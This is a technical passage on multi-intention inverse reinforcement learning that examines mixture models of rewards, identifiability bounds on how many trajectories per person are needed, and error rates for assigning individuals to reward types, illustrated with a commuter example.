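If every mouse pursued all three of these aims, a model with one label per mouse could not have found them. It would have given each mouse a blend of the three, and mice that spent different amounts of time exploring might have looked like different types. A model with one label per trajectory would probably have failed too, since a mouse can pursue several aims in a 500-step trajectory. But PRISM has no term for which mouse is acting, so its result doesn't show how the aims were distributed among the mice.

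The table gives PRISM's scores on trajectories held out from fitting, for the mice and for BridgeData V2, a set of robot-arm demonstrations. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

| Number of rewards | Mice | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The scores for the mice keep rising after four rewards, though more slowly, and the paper describes this as levelling off. For the robot arm, the researchers stopped at four because additional rewards picked out brief gripper adjustments that they couldn't interpret.

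Part of the rise may occur because the network receives the current action before it sets the weights on the rewards for that step. If the scores use those weights, as the equations suggest, the model has partial access to the action it is supposed to predict. The mice had four possible actions, so four rewards could stand for one action each. The water and home rewards are more convincing than the scores, because the greedy routes they imply lead to the port and the entrance.

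### Personal mixing weights

An intermediate model can represent a person who usually, but not always, wants the same thing. All people share the rewards R₁, …, R_K, but person i has their own mixing weights π_i1, …, π_iK, which add up to one. Each trip draws its type from these weights, so the likelihood of a person's M trips is

P(x_i1, …, x_iM | π_i) = ∏_j [π_i1·P(x_ij | R₁) + … + π_iK·P(x_ij | R_K)].

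The personal weights vary around the population shares π₁, …, π_K. A common choice is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κπ₁, …, κπ_K, where a larger κ keeps each person's weights closer to the population shares.

As κ grows without limit, everyone's weights become equal to the population shares, and the likelihood becomes that of the per-trajectory model:

∏_j Σ_k π_k·P(x_ij | R_k).

As κ shrinks to 0, each person puts all their weight on a single type. Averaging over which type that is gives the per-person model:

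Σ_k π_k ∏_j P(x_ij | R_k).

The only difference is whether the sum over types is inside or outside the product over trips. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (2007) uses the same interchange of sum and product to relate mixtures within individuals to mixtures across a population.

The commuter who took seven quiet roads on each of four trips and four quiet roads on the fifth is a case between the limits. The two types are again known and equally common.

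| κ | Prior chance that two of a person's trips share a reward | Probability that the odd trip is quiet-loving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no limit (per-trajectory) | 50% | 16% |
| 4 | 60% | 35% |
| 1 | 75% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 85% |
| 0 (per-person) | 100% | over 99.9% |

When the number of reward types isn't fixed in advance, statisticians use a hierarchical Dirichlet process. *Graphical Dirichlet Process for Clustering Non-Exchangeable Grouped Data* (2023) writes it in two stages. First, a Dirichlet process with concentration α produces a shared distribution G over rewards. Each person's distribution is then drawn from a second Dirichlet process with concentration κ, centred on G. As *Incorporating Prior Knowledge of Latent Group Structure in Panel Data Models* (2022) explains, every person's distribution uses the same rewards as G, with different weights. Without the first stage, two people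 would almost never share a reward.

*Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes for Multi-Level Non-Parametric Admixture Modeling* (2015) describes the corresponding seating rule. Each person has a separate restaurant, but all the restaurants share a menu. A person's trips choose tables in that person's restaurant by the usual rule with concentration κ, and each table has one reward from the menu. The prior chance that two of a person's trips share a reward is

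1/(1 + κ) + [κ/(1 + κ)]·[1/(1 + α)].

The first term is the chance that two trips by the same person share a table, and the second is the chance that they sit at separate tables with the same reward. With α = κ = 1, the two trips have a 75% chance of having the same reward, compared with 50% for trips by two strangers. The limits are exact here too. A very large κ gives every trip its own table, and a κ of 0 puts all of a person's trips at the same table.

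The R package *dirichletprocess* (2026) implements this model and includes an example in which two simulated groups share one component and each has another of its own. An IRL analyst would have to replace the example's beta distributions with trajectory likelihoods. None of the IRL methods described so far gives each person their own weights over shared rewards.

### What the extra weights cost

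With one trip per person, κ drops out of the likelihood and the intermediate model is identical to both simpler ones, so at least some people have to supply two or more trips. The rewards can still be learned from everyone's trips together, so having few trips from a person mainly makes that person's weights unreliable.

Estimating those weights takes many trips. Even if the analyst knows both rewards, the estimated share of quiet days has a standard error of about 0.18 after ten trips by the half-and-half commuter. The standard error would still be 0.16 if the type of each day were visible, so most of the uncertainty comes from having seen only ten days. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 34 trips.

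Behaviour that is common to several aims adds no information about a person's reward weights. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of a driver with three possible destinations along the same road. Every choice before the first exit fits all three destinations, so a recording that stops there gives no information about the driver's weights, however long it is.

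The data may also show that the extra flexibility is hardly needed. *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data* (2021) fitted a related model with nine profiles to survey answers about disability. The Dirichlet parameters, which correspond to κπ₁, …, κπ_K, summed to about 0.15. At that value, two draws from the same person's weights match about 89% of the time, so most people are close to the per-person limit.

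An analyst who wants to count types of people can also cluster the weights. The nested Dirichlet process does this by letting several people have exactly the same distribution over rewards. A type is then a mix of rewards, such as quiet on three days out of four, so the number of types can differ from the number of rewards.

### When are two types in one person a finding?

Switching rewards are easy to find because they can fit almost any behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that may change at every step. Any behaviour that gives every action some probability is optimal under infinitely many sequences of such rewards, so they look for the sequence with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extends each stretch for as long as a constant reward fits, and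 starts a new stretch when none does.

When the behaviour is known exactly, this gives the smallest number of reward switches that can explain it. If that number is zero, a single reward is enough, even if the person's actions change over time. With a fixed deadline, for example, the best action in a given place can depend on how much time is left. A commuter who takes quiet roads early in a trip and fast ones near the end may have wanted the same thing throughout. The true number of switches can be larger than the minimum, so preferring few switches is an assumption about people rather than a conclusion from the data.

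With a limited number of trips, the labels can make a person with one reward look like a mixture. *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data* summarises how many profiles a person draws on by taking the exponential of the entropy of their weights, which gives 1 for a person with one reward and 2 for an even split between two. A commuter who is always quiet-loving should score 1. But the per-trajectory model in the earlier example gives such a commuter's ten-choice trips a 13% average probability of belonging to the other type, and weights of 0.87 and 0.13 give a score of about 1.5.

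The intermediate model reduces this error by using the commuter's other trips. However, Russo (2019), in *Multivariate mixed membership modeling*, warns that mixed membership models may need many profiles to fit well, which makes the results hard to interpret. Some of those profiles may only reflect something missing from the model, like the depot in the earlier example.

Better evidence comes from correct predictions that the fit did not guarantee. Suppose the January trips on which a commuter prefers quiet all fall on Mondays and Fridays. If the same pattern predicts the commuter's choices in February, the two rewards describe something real about the commuter. The evidence is also stronger if the second reward returns several times and appears in other people's trips.

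When a person's reward changes predictably, the change can be described as a switch between two rewards or as one reward with more features. A commuter who wants quiet only when it rains has two rewards if the model leaves out weather, but only one if the features include "quiet road in the rain". In Nguyen and colleagues' taxi model, speed influences the switches between rewards. They keep it out of the rewards themselves because drivers usually can't know in advance how fast they can go on each road, and so can't plan around it.

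That argument suggests testing whether the commuter plans for rain. If the commuter checks the forecast and chooses a route with rain in mind, weather belongs in the reward, and one type is enough. If the commuter sets out on the fast road and changes course when the rain starts, a switch between two rewards describes the behavior better.

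## How many trajectories per person make the types identifiable?

Knowing which trips came from the same commuter helps the analyst assign that commuter to a type and work out which types the population contains. Suppose each trip passes only one junction and thousands of commuters record one trip each. The data then give only the share of trips on the quiet road. A share of 50% fits a population in which half the commuters take the quiet road with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3, but it fits equally well if everyone takes it with probability 0.5. Recruiting more commuters would make the estimated share more precise but would not distinguish these two populations.

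If each commuter records two trips and the analyst can link them, the data also show how often a commuter takes the quiet road both times. This happens 25% of the time if everyone has p = 0.5 and 29% of the time in the split population, so two linked trips per person are enough to rule out a single type.

A mixture is identifiable if data from an unlimited number of people, with a fixed number M of trajectories from each, would distinguish it from every other mixture with no more types. The question is how large M has to be.

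Identity also helps in a related problem. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) considers records that show what happened but not which actions caused it. If the records are anonymous, several combinations of actions and dynamics can generally explain them. Knowing which demonstrator produced each record helps because demonstrators choose actions with different probabilities in the same environment.

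### Two trips or three

Two trips per person can rule out a single type, but they don't determine what the two types are. A population with 20% of commuters at p = 0.9 and 80% at p = 0.4 gives the same two-trip data as the even split between 0.7 and 0.3. The chance that both trips are quiet is

0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.29 in one population, and

0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.29 in the other.

In both populations, the chance that both trips are fast is also 0.29, and the chance of one of each is 0.42. In fact, for any share of quieter commuters between about 14% and 86%, some pair of values of p fits the same data.

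The candidate populations also have different average rewards. With β = 1, the average weight on quietness is 0 in the evenly split population and about 0.12 in the other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that an analyst can't learn the average reward of a mixed group from anonymous preferences.

The table gives the probability that all of a commuter's trips are quiet, for four populations and up to four trips.

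| Population | 1 trip | 2 trips | 3 trips | 4 trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Half at 0.7, half at 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.290 | 0.185 | 0.124 |
| 20% at 0.9, 80% at 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.290 | 0.197 | 0.152 |
| One-eighth at 0.9, one-eighth at 0.1, the rest at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.290 | 0.185 | 0.129 |

Three trips per person distinguish the two populations with two types, but the difference is small (0.185 against 0.197). If the even split is the true one, the data typically favour it by 20 to 1 only with about 600 commuters at three trips each, or about 90 at five trips each. Identifiability guarantees only that a large enough sample would distinguish the populations, so collecting more trips per person than the minimum can greatly reduce the number of people needed.

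The last row matters for counting types. With three trips per person, a population with three types gives exactly the same data as the even split. An analyst who prefers the simplest explanation will correctly choose two types, but the data alone don't exclude three. A fourth trip per person distinguishes the two populations.

### Bounds for any kind of behaviour

*An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) studies the general version of this problem, in which data come in groups and all the observations in a group are independent draws from the same mixture component. In the per-person model, the group is a person, the observation is a trajectory, and the component is the probability distribution over trajectories that a type produces. The paper makes no assumption about the form of these distributions.

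They prove that 2K − 1 observations per group are enough to identify any mixture of K components, and that for every K of at least 2, some mixture cannot be identified from 2K − 2. They also ask how many observations are needed to rule out every other mixture, including those with more components. The table lists both numbers, along with results for components that satisfy extra conditions.

| Condition on the types | Trajectories per person to exclude other mixtures with at most K types | Trajectories per person to exclude all other mixtures |
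| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2K − 1 | 2K |
| Linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
| Jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

For the commuters with one junction per trip, 2K − 1 is the number of unknowns in a mixture of K types, which has K values of p and K − 1 free shares. With M trips per person, the data supply M separate numbers, such as the probability that the first trip is quiet, the probability that the first two are both quiet, and so on up to all M. With fewer than 2K − 1 trips, there are therefore more unknowns than equations.

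Types are linearly independent if no type's distribution over trajectories is a weighted sum of the others', where weights can be negative. With one junction per trip, any two different types are linearly independent, but no three are. For example, the distribution for a type with p = 0.5 is the average of those for types with p = 0.7 and p = 0.3. Identifying three such types takes five trips per person. If each trip gives more information about the traveller, a third type's distribution is much less likely to be a weighted sum of the other two, and three trips are usually enough.

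Joint irreducibility is stricter. It requires that a weighted sum of the types' distributions is never a valid probability distribution if any of the weights is negative. The types at 0.7 and 0.3 fail this test, because 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is a valid probability and is one of the types in the rival mixture above. The condition holds if each type sometimes does something that no other type ever does, a simple case given in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020).

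The Boltzmann likelihood rules out that case because it gives every action a positive probability under every reward. If all types can start from the same states and there are finitely many possible trajectories, subtracting a small enough multiple of one type's distribution from another's and rescaling always leaves a valid distribution, so Boltzmann types are never jointly irreducible. A similar adjustment to two types at once produces a different mixture with the same distribution over pairs of trajectories. Two trajectories per person are therefore not enough to identify the types without further knowledge of how each type behaves.

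The conditions in the table leave a wide gap between three and 2K − 1. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, fill it with a number k, chosen so that any k of the K types are linearly independent. The mixture is then identifiable if

M ≥ (2K − 1)/(k − 1),

and they show that no smaller bound holds for all such mixtures. If each trip passes two similar junctions, any three types are linearly independent but four are not, so k = 3. Five types then need five trips, compared with nine if each trip passes one junction.

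Ritchie and colleagues consider the general bound of 2K − 1 "probably pessimistic". They also show that if the mixture is identifiable and the analyst knows K, their method recovers the true components and shares as the number of groups grows.

Some estimation methods split each group of observations into pairs or triplets. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, warn that this may severely limit what the analyst can learn about the mixture. An analyst with ten trips per commuter should therefore keep all ten linked, even if a method needs only pairs.

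### Steps within a trajectory

In the per-trajectory model, each trajectory is its own group, so M = 1, and the general bound alone would allow only one type. The per-trajectory methods described earlier still often recover several rewards from anonymous data, partly because the steps within a trajectory also form a group.

On a trip past ten similar junctions, the commuter makes ten independent choices with the same p, so the trip provides ten observations from one type. The condition 2K − 1 ≤ 10 then allows up to five types, even if we don't know who made the trip. Anonymous trips with only two junctions each have the same ambiguity as two linked trips with one junction each, so they can't distinguish the even split from the mixture of 0.9 and 0.4.

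When the analyst can link a person's trips, all M·H choices belong to one group, and the condition becomes

M·H ≥ 2K − 1.

Up to ten types are identifiable from two linked trips of ten choices each, and up to fifteen from three. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher's result gives the same limit for three trips. With ten similar junctions, any eleven types are linearly independent, so k = 11 and the condition on the number of types K is 2K − 1 ≤ 30.

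If H is already well above 2K − 1, linking trips isn't necessary for identifiability, though it still reduces the number of people needed for a precise estimate.

The form of the Boltzmann likelihood also provides information, because one reward has to explain a commuter's choices at every junction. With only one kind of junction, this imposes no restriction, since every p between 0 and 1 corresponds to some weight w. But suppose some junctions offer a road that is twice as quiet, so its advantage is 2w instead of w. A commuter with p = 0.7 at ordinary junctions takes this road 84% of the time, and one with p = 0.3 takes it 16% of the time. In the evenly split population, the overall share at these junctions is 50%. In the population with 20% at 0.9 and 80% at 0.4, it is 44%. Even anonymous single choices can therefore distinguish two populations that looked identical with only one kind of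 junction.

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, turn this idea into a theorem for unlabelled trajectories. Their model combines K rewards with L levels of decision noise, and each trajectory has one reward and one noise level throughout. On a problem with |S| states, trajectories of at least

2KL|S| − 1 steps

determine the rewards, the noise levels and the share of each combination. The analyst must know how actions change the state, how strongly the agent discounts the future and how starting states arise. It must also be possible to get from every state to every other one. The rewards have to be weighted sums of suitable known features, on a fixed scale.

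For a problem the size of Choi and Kim's gridworld, with 64 cells, three rewards and one noise level, the theorem's guarantee requires 383 steps. Their trajectories had 40, so a typical experiment can fall far short of the guarantee. Their types may still have been identifiable, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary.

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that trajectories can be shorter than the theorem requires. They used a grid of 80 cells and 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, and considered up to four rewards and four noise levels. The theorem would have required 2,559 steps per trajectory to cover every mixture considered. A score that penalises extra parameters selected both the number of rewards and the number of noise levels correctly in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the true mixture. In another experiment, with only ten steps per trajectory, adding trajectories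 still improved the estimated rewards.

### Results from the economics of repeated choices

Economists face the same problem with panel data, which follow the same people over several periods. In *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) show how many periods are enough to identify the types when a person's choices depend on a changing state. Each period contains one choice, so it corresponds to one step in a trajectory, not a whole trajectory.

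In a simple case, three periods are enough. An earlier version, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, sets out the conditions in detail:

- a person's choice depends on the current state but not on the previous choice;
- any state can follow any other, whatever the person chooses, and the probabilities of moving between states are the same for every type;
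- the state takes enough different values, and the types respond to them differently enough;
- for some state, the probability of starting there and choosing a given action is different for every type.

If the first observation doesn't distinguish the types in this way, the requirement rises to four periods.

The condition on states can greatly change how many choices the analyst needs per person. For example, three types of commuter might take the quiet road with probabilities 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. If they face only that choice, the third type is a blend of the other two, and the analyst needs five choices per person. If they also meet junctions between a toll road and a free road, and pay the toll with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the third type is no longer a blend. Three choices can then be enough if either kind of junction may follow the other. When the state never varies, Kasahara and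 Shimotsu's condition is again 2K − 1 periods.

They call it state dependence when a past choice affects the current one, as when taking the quiet road yesterday makes a commuter more likely to take it today. In this case they require six periods. They look at people who were in one chosen state in periods 1, 3 and 5. Within each type, the outcomes in periods 2, 4 and 6 are then independent of one another, which again gives three separate observations. The process must follow the same rules in every period and depend only on the period before. The types must also differ enough in how they leave the chosen state and return to it.

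In *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, a 2023 working paper, Higgins and Jochmans reduce the number of periods needed from six to four. They also argue that the six-period result is incomplete, because it identifies the types' behaviour separately for each starting state without matching the types across states. An analyst might learn that some commuters take the quiet road 70% of the time and others 30%, and that some pay tolls 90% of the time and others 20%, but not whether the type that usually takes the quiet road is also the type that usually pays tolls.

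Higgins and Jochmans match the types across states using the probabilities of moving between states over several steps. Earlier work with four periods matched them by assuming a ranking of the types, for example that one type always makes higher choices on average. Their method doesn't need this assumption, and their conditions also identify the number of types from the data. If a choice depends on the last p periods instead of just one, they need 3 + p periods.

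Four observations per person may be enough to identify the types but too few to estimate them well. Higgins and Jochmans simulated 500 people of two types, each observed four times. The estimated share of the smaller type averaged 0.41, close to the true value of 0.40, but its standard deviation was 0.07, so a single study could easily produce an estimate of 0.33 or 0.48.

Typical IRL problems meet some of these conditions by construction. The Boltzmann model assumes that choices depend only on the current state, and analysts usually assume that the environment works the same way for everyone. But an agent on a grid can move only to nearby cells, so it can't go directly between most pairs of states. Kasahara and Shimotsu discuss a similar restriction in a study of bus engines, where mileage rises by only a few units at a time unless the operator replaces the engine. They can still identify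 three types from four periods in that example.

Higgins and Jochmans allow missing transitions but require that people return to earlier states. A commuter who passes ten different junctions once each never returns to one, so the analyst would have to treat some junctions as equivalent or link several of the commuter's trips.

### Do real demonstrations meet the assumptions?

The grouped-data theorems assume that a person's trajectories are independent once the type is fixed, but habit breaks this assumption. Suppose everyone has p = 0.5, but on the second trip 16% of commuters repeat their first choice and the rest choose afresh. The chance that both trips are quiet is 0.5 × (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5) = 0.29, the same as in the even split between types with p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, so a model that ignores habit would find two types in a population that has one.

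A third trip distinguishes habit from the two types. If commuters copy the previous trip in the same way each time, all three trips are quiet with probability 0.168, compared with 0.185 for the two types. Habit also makes quiet–quiet–fast more common than quiet–fast–quiet, while the two sequences are equally common in a mixture of stable types. Kasahara and Shimotsu note that economists often use mixture models to separate lasting differences between people from the effects of past choices.

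Independence can also fail when trips share circumstances. Five trips during one week of roadworks are less informative than five trips spread over a year. The analyst may have M trips per person but the equivalent of roughly one or two independent ones.

The theorems also require each person's type to stay the same across trips. If each commuter drew a new type for every trip, two trips by the same commuter would be no more alike than trips by strangers, and the two-trip data would match a single type with p = 0.5. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) makes the same assumption about consumers' repeated purchases. It warns that if preferences change over time, its measure will average over those preferences and may understate the differences between people.

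A study of migrating white storks shows how hard it can be to satisfy both assumptions. Zhu and colleagues applied their model to 140 yearly migration records from 79 birds and selected four rewards and three noise levels. Their method treats the records as independent, although some birds contributed more than one. Grouping the records by bird would account for this, but it would give each bird only one label. That would be wrong if individual storks change as they age, and younger birds did tend to belong to a class that migrated southwest, while older birds tended to belong to one that stayed in the north.

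Starting states cause a different problem when they depend on the person rather than being random. Commuters, for example, usually leave from home. Two people with the same reward who live at opposite ends of a city will never produce the same trajectory, and a method that makes no assumption about behaviour could assign them to different types because of where they live. An IRL model avoids this if it takes the starting state as given and scores only the choices.

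A person's trips don't all have to follow the same route, however. Vandermeulen and Scott cite a result that three observations per group are still enough when each observation has its own distribution, as long as the types are linearly independent in each one. An experimenter could therefore give everyone the same set of three different routes.

Not everyone has to supply the minimum number of trajectories. If some commuters record five trips and others only one, the data from those with five can identify the types, and the single trips can still improve the estimates. This works only if the number of trips a person records is unrelated to their type. People who record many trips may be keener drivers, in which case the share of each type among them won't match its share in the whole group.

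All these results assume a large number of people, which IRL experiments rarely have. In Choi and Kim's Mario Bros. data, four players each supplied three games. Three games per player would be enough if the four styles were linearly independent, while the general bound is seven. But the small number of players is also an obstacle, because with one player per style, there is no larger population from which to learn how often players of each style repeat themselves.

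### Identifying behaviour and identifying rewards

The grouped-data theorems show that each type's distribution over trajectories can be identified, which describes the type's behaviour. Inferring a reward from that distribution is a separate problem, and more trajectories per person may not solve it.

Rewards that lead to the same behaviour, like those on the grid without blue objects, count as one component no matter how many trajectories each person supplies. Zhu and colleagues describe two changes to a reward that never affect behaviour in their model. One is a change of scale that the noise level offsets, as with w and β. The other, called potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering certain states and subtracts an equivalent amount for leaving them.

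They remove both ambiguities by convention, fixing the scale of the reward and its average over the actions in each state. This convention affects what counts as a type. For commuters who care only about quiet, a fixed scale leaves two possible rewards, one for quiet and one against it. People with p = 0.65 and p = 0.75 would share a reward and differ only in the noise in their choices, whereas a model with fixed noise would give them different rewards.

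Conversely, one reward can produce several kinds of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but differ in how far ahead they plan. A short-sighted commuter might take a fast road that leads to a noisy district, while a far-sighted one with the same tastes avoids it. Linked trips can reliably show that the two behave differently, but a model that assumes a common planning horizon will wrongly attribute the difference to their rewards. The paper shows that with the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that fit the behaviour may not include the true one.

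Adding more people doesn't necessarily help with this step either. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a case in which the reward can't be identified, even up to an added constant, however many experts are observed. It suggests restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, and identification becomes easier with fewer features.

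## How many trajectories does it take to place one person in the right type?

An analyst can know exactly which types a population contains and still not know which type a particular commuter belongs to. The 2K − 1 rule is about identifying the types from a very large group, and it doesn't measure how reliable one person's label is. Suppose the analyst knows that the two commuter types have p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 and are equally common. A commuter whose only trip has five quiet roads and five fast ones is equally likely to be either type. To tell which, the analyst needs more choices by that commuter, since data from other commuters won't help.

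### How the evidence grows

If all of a person's trips share a label, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. After M trips, the log odds between types A and B are

log(π_A/π_B) + log[P(x₁ | R_A)/P(x₁ | R_B)] + … + log[P(x_M | R_A)/P(x_M | R_B)].

If the person really is of type A, each trip adds the same amount on average. That amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two types' distributions over trips:

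D(A‖B) = Σ_x P(x | R_A) · log[P(x | R_A)/P(x | R_B)],

where the sum runs over all possible trips x. As Nielsen (2022), in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, points out, the divergence isn't a true distance, partly because D(A‖B) and D(B‖A) can differ.

For the two commuter types, the divergence is 0.34 per choice (with natural logarithms), or 3.39 per ten-choice trip. The mean log odds therefore grow in proportion to M, and a typical trip multiplies the odds by about 30. The standard deviation grows more slowly, in proportion to √M. After one trip, the log odds have a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so they quite often favor the wrong type. After ten trips, the mean is 34 and the standard deviation is 7.8.

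If each trip has its own label, every label rests on the evidence of one trip, however many the commuter makes.

### The chance of a mistake

An analyst who gives a single ten-choice trip its more probable label, and tosses a coin when five of the ten chosen roads are quiet, will be wrong 9.9% of the time. The 13% in earlier examples was the error rate for a sampler that draws the label at random according to its probabilities. The table covers larger numbers of trips, and its last column gives an upper limit on the error when each person gets one label.

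| Trips by one commuter | Separate labels: at least one wrong | One shared label: wrong | Chernoff bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 21% |
| 2 | 19% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.43% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.0016% | 0.008% |

With ten trips per commuter, separate labels include at least one mistake for about two commuters in three, while the shared label is wrong for about 1.6 in 100,000. The two columns count different errors, and one wrong label among ten is a smaller failure than a wrong label for the whole person. The gap is still large when counted by trip, with 9.9% of trips mislabeled under separate labels and 0.0016% under the shared label.

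An analyst who has already labelled the trips separately can recover much of this accuracy by taking a majority vote for each person. With ten trips per person, the vote is wrong 0.08% of the time. That is still about 50 times the error rate of the shared label, because the vote gives a trip with six quiet roads the same weight as a trip with ten.

The Chernoff bound comes from a short argument. With equally common types, the best possible rule errs with probability Σ_x min[½P(x | R_A), ½P(x | R_B)]. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than a^s · b^(1 − s), for any s between 0 and 1. Substituting this expression and choosing the best s gives the Chernoff information,

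C(A, B) = max over s of −log Σ_x P(x | R_A)^s · P(x | R_B)^(1 − s).

Because the trips are independent given the type, the error after M trips is at most ½·exp(−M·C). Nielsen notes that the Chernoff information was introduced to bound this kind of error. *Distinguishability and Accessible Information in Quantum Theory* omits the factor of one half, which makes its bound slightly weaker when the types are equally common.

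For the commuters, C is 0.087 per choice, or 0.87 per trip, so each extra trip multiplies the bound by 0.42. The bound on the error falls below 1% after five trips, though the exact calculation shows that four are enough. Without the factor of one half, the bound would take six trips to fall below 1%.

The error falls at a rate of 0.87 per trip, much more slowly than the log odds grow (3.39 per trip), because mistakes come from unusual records. A quiet-loving commuter is placed in the wrong type when about half of their choices happen to be fast. The Chernoff information measures how improbable such a record is, because it equals the divergence between a commuter with p = 0.5 and either real type.

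The analyst can catch most of the wrong labels because the odds behind them are weak. After four trips, about 80% of the wrong labels belong to commuters with 19, 20 or 21 quiet roads out of 40, for whom the odds are no better than 5.4 to 1. Only 1.4% of commuters have such totals. If the analyst waited for another trip before labelling them, fewer than 0.1% of all commuters would have a wrong label.

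Miles and Webber (2024) prove in *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains* that when two types are equally common, no method can have an error below ¼·exp(−D), where D is the divergence for the whole record. For one commuter trip, this bound is 0.8%, well below the true error of 9.9%. They also suggest that doubling the length of a record roughly squares the error rate, taking it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. For the commuter, going from one trip to two only reduces the error from 9.9% to 3.3%. The rule describes the exponential part of the decline and leaves out the factors in front of it, which matter for short records.

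### Closer, rarer and more numerous types

Four trips are enough only because the two types are far apart. If p is 0.55 for one type and 0.45 for the other, a single trip is assigned to the wrong type 38% of the time, and ten trips with a shared label are still assigned wrongly 16% of the time. If the ten trips have separate labels, at least one is wrong 99% of the time. Getting the error below 1% with a shared label takes 54 trips by the exact calculation and 78 by the Chernoff bound. The gap between the two values of p is a quarter of what it was before, which makes the Chernoff information about 17 times smaller.

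With more than two types, the closest pair determines how fast the error falls. Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, state the classical result that, with a finite number of known types, the error eventually falls exponentially at a rate equal to the smallest Chernoff information between any two types. If the population also contains commuters with p = 0.5, the rate drops from 0.087 per choice to 0.021, so the analyst needs roughly four times as many trips.

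Park and Lee also work out the rate for an analyst who names two of the three commuter types instead of one. The chance that the true type is not among the two falls at the earlier rate of 0.087 per choice. A few trips can therefore rule out one extreme type, but separating the other extreme from the middle type takes many more.

In both results the rate doesn't depend on how common the types are. The shares still matter a good deal when there are few trips, because an overall error rate can hide poor results for a small type. Suppose that only 10% of commuters prefer fast roads. After one trip, the most probable label is wrong for 4.5% of all commuters, fewer than before, but for 35% of the commuters in the rare type. After four trips, it is wrong for 1.5% of them.

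A nonparametric model can also place the commuter in a new cluster, and the probability of this falls slowly as trips accumulate. Suppose ten other commuters are in the quiet-loving cluster, α = 1, and the base distribution spreads p evenly between 0 and 1. For a commuter with exactly 70% quiet roads, the probability of a new cluster is 1.8% after four trips and takes 13 trips to fall below 1%. It falls slowly because the evidence against a new type with a similar reward grows only with the logarithm of M, whereas the evidence against the opposite type grows in proportion to M.

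### More trajectories or longer ones?

When the types are known and every choice is informative, it doesn't matter whether the choices come from one long trip or several short ones. Either way, it takes 31 of the commuter's choices to bring the error below 1%. In most environments, though, some steps are more informative than others.

Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, study trajectories that each come from one of K unknown processes, and their formula shows where the evidence comes from. For one trajectory, the divergence between two types is

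D(A‖B) = D(starting states) + Σ_s (expected visits to s) · D(next steps from s),

where s runs over the states. The formula carries over to IRL, where the next step includes the person's choice of action. A state adds little if the person rarely visits it or if both types act alike there.

Suppose the commuter chooses between quiet and fast roads at the first three junctions and then joins a motorway with no exits. Recording another hour on the motorway adds nothing to the sum, while each new trip adds three informative choices. It would take eleven such trips to bring the error below 1%. The same problem arises when an agent on a grid settles beside the first reward it finds, and a new starting point may take it past a different reward.

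The first term of the formula counts once per trajectory. If the two types tend to start from different places, each new trajectory adds evidence from its starting state, but making a trajectory longer adds no more of that evidence. An IRL model that takes the starting state as given leaves the term out.

New trajectories also show whether a person's preferences change from day to day. A commuter who prefers quiet on half of all days might record a single trip of 100 choices on one of those days. The label would look practically certain but be wrong for half of the commuter's other days. If the 100 choices came from ten trips on unrelated days, the chance that all ten fell on the same kind of day would be 0.2%.

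But if every trip has its own label, only longer trips make the labels more reliable. Lee and colleagues show that to place all T trajectories correctly, each must grow in length at least in proportion to log T, because more trajectories mean more chances for a mistake. If twenty commuters make ten trips each, labelling each trip separately misplaces about 20 of the 200 trips on average. For a 95% chance of labelling all 200 correctly, each trip would need about 70 choices instead of ten.

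The simulations by Miles and Webber show the same limit when the types are unknown. With four types, adding trajectories at first made the labels more accurate, because the method learned the types better, but accuracy then levelled off at a value that depended on the length of the trajectories.

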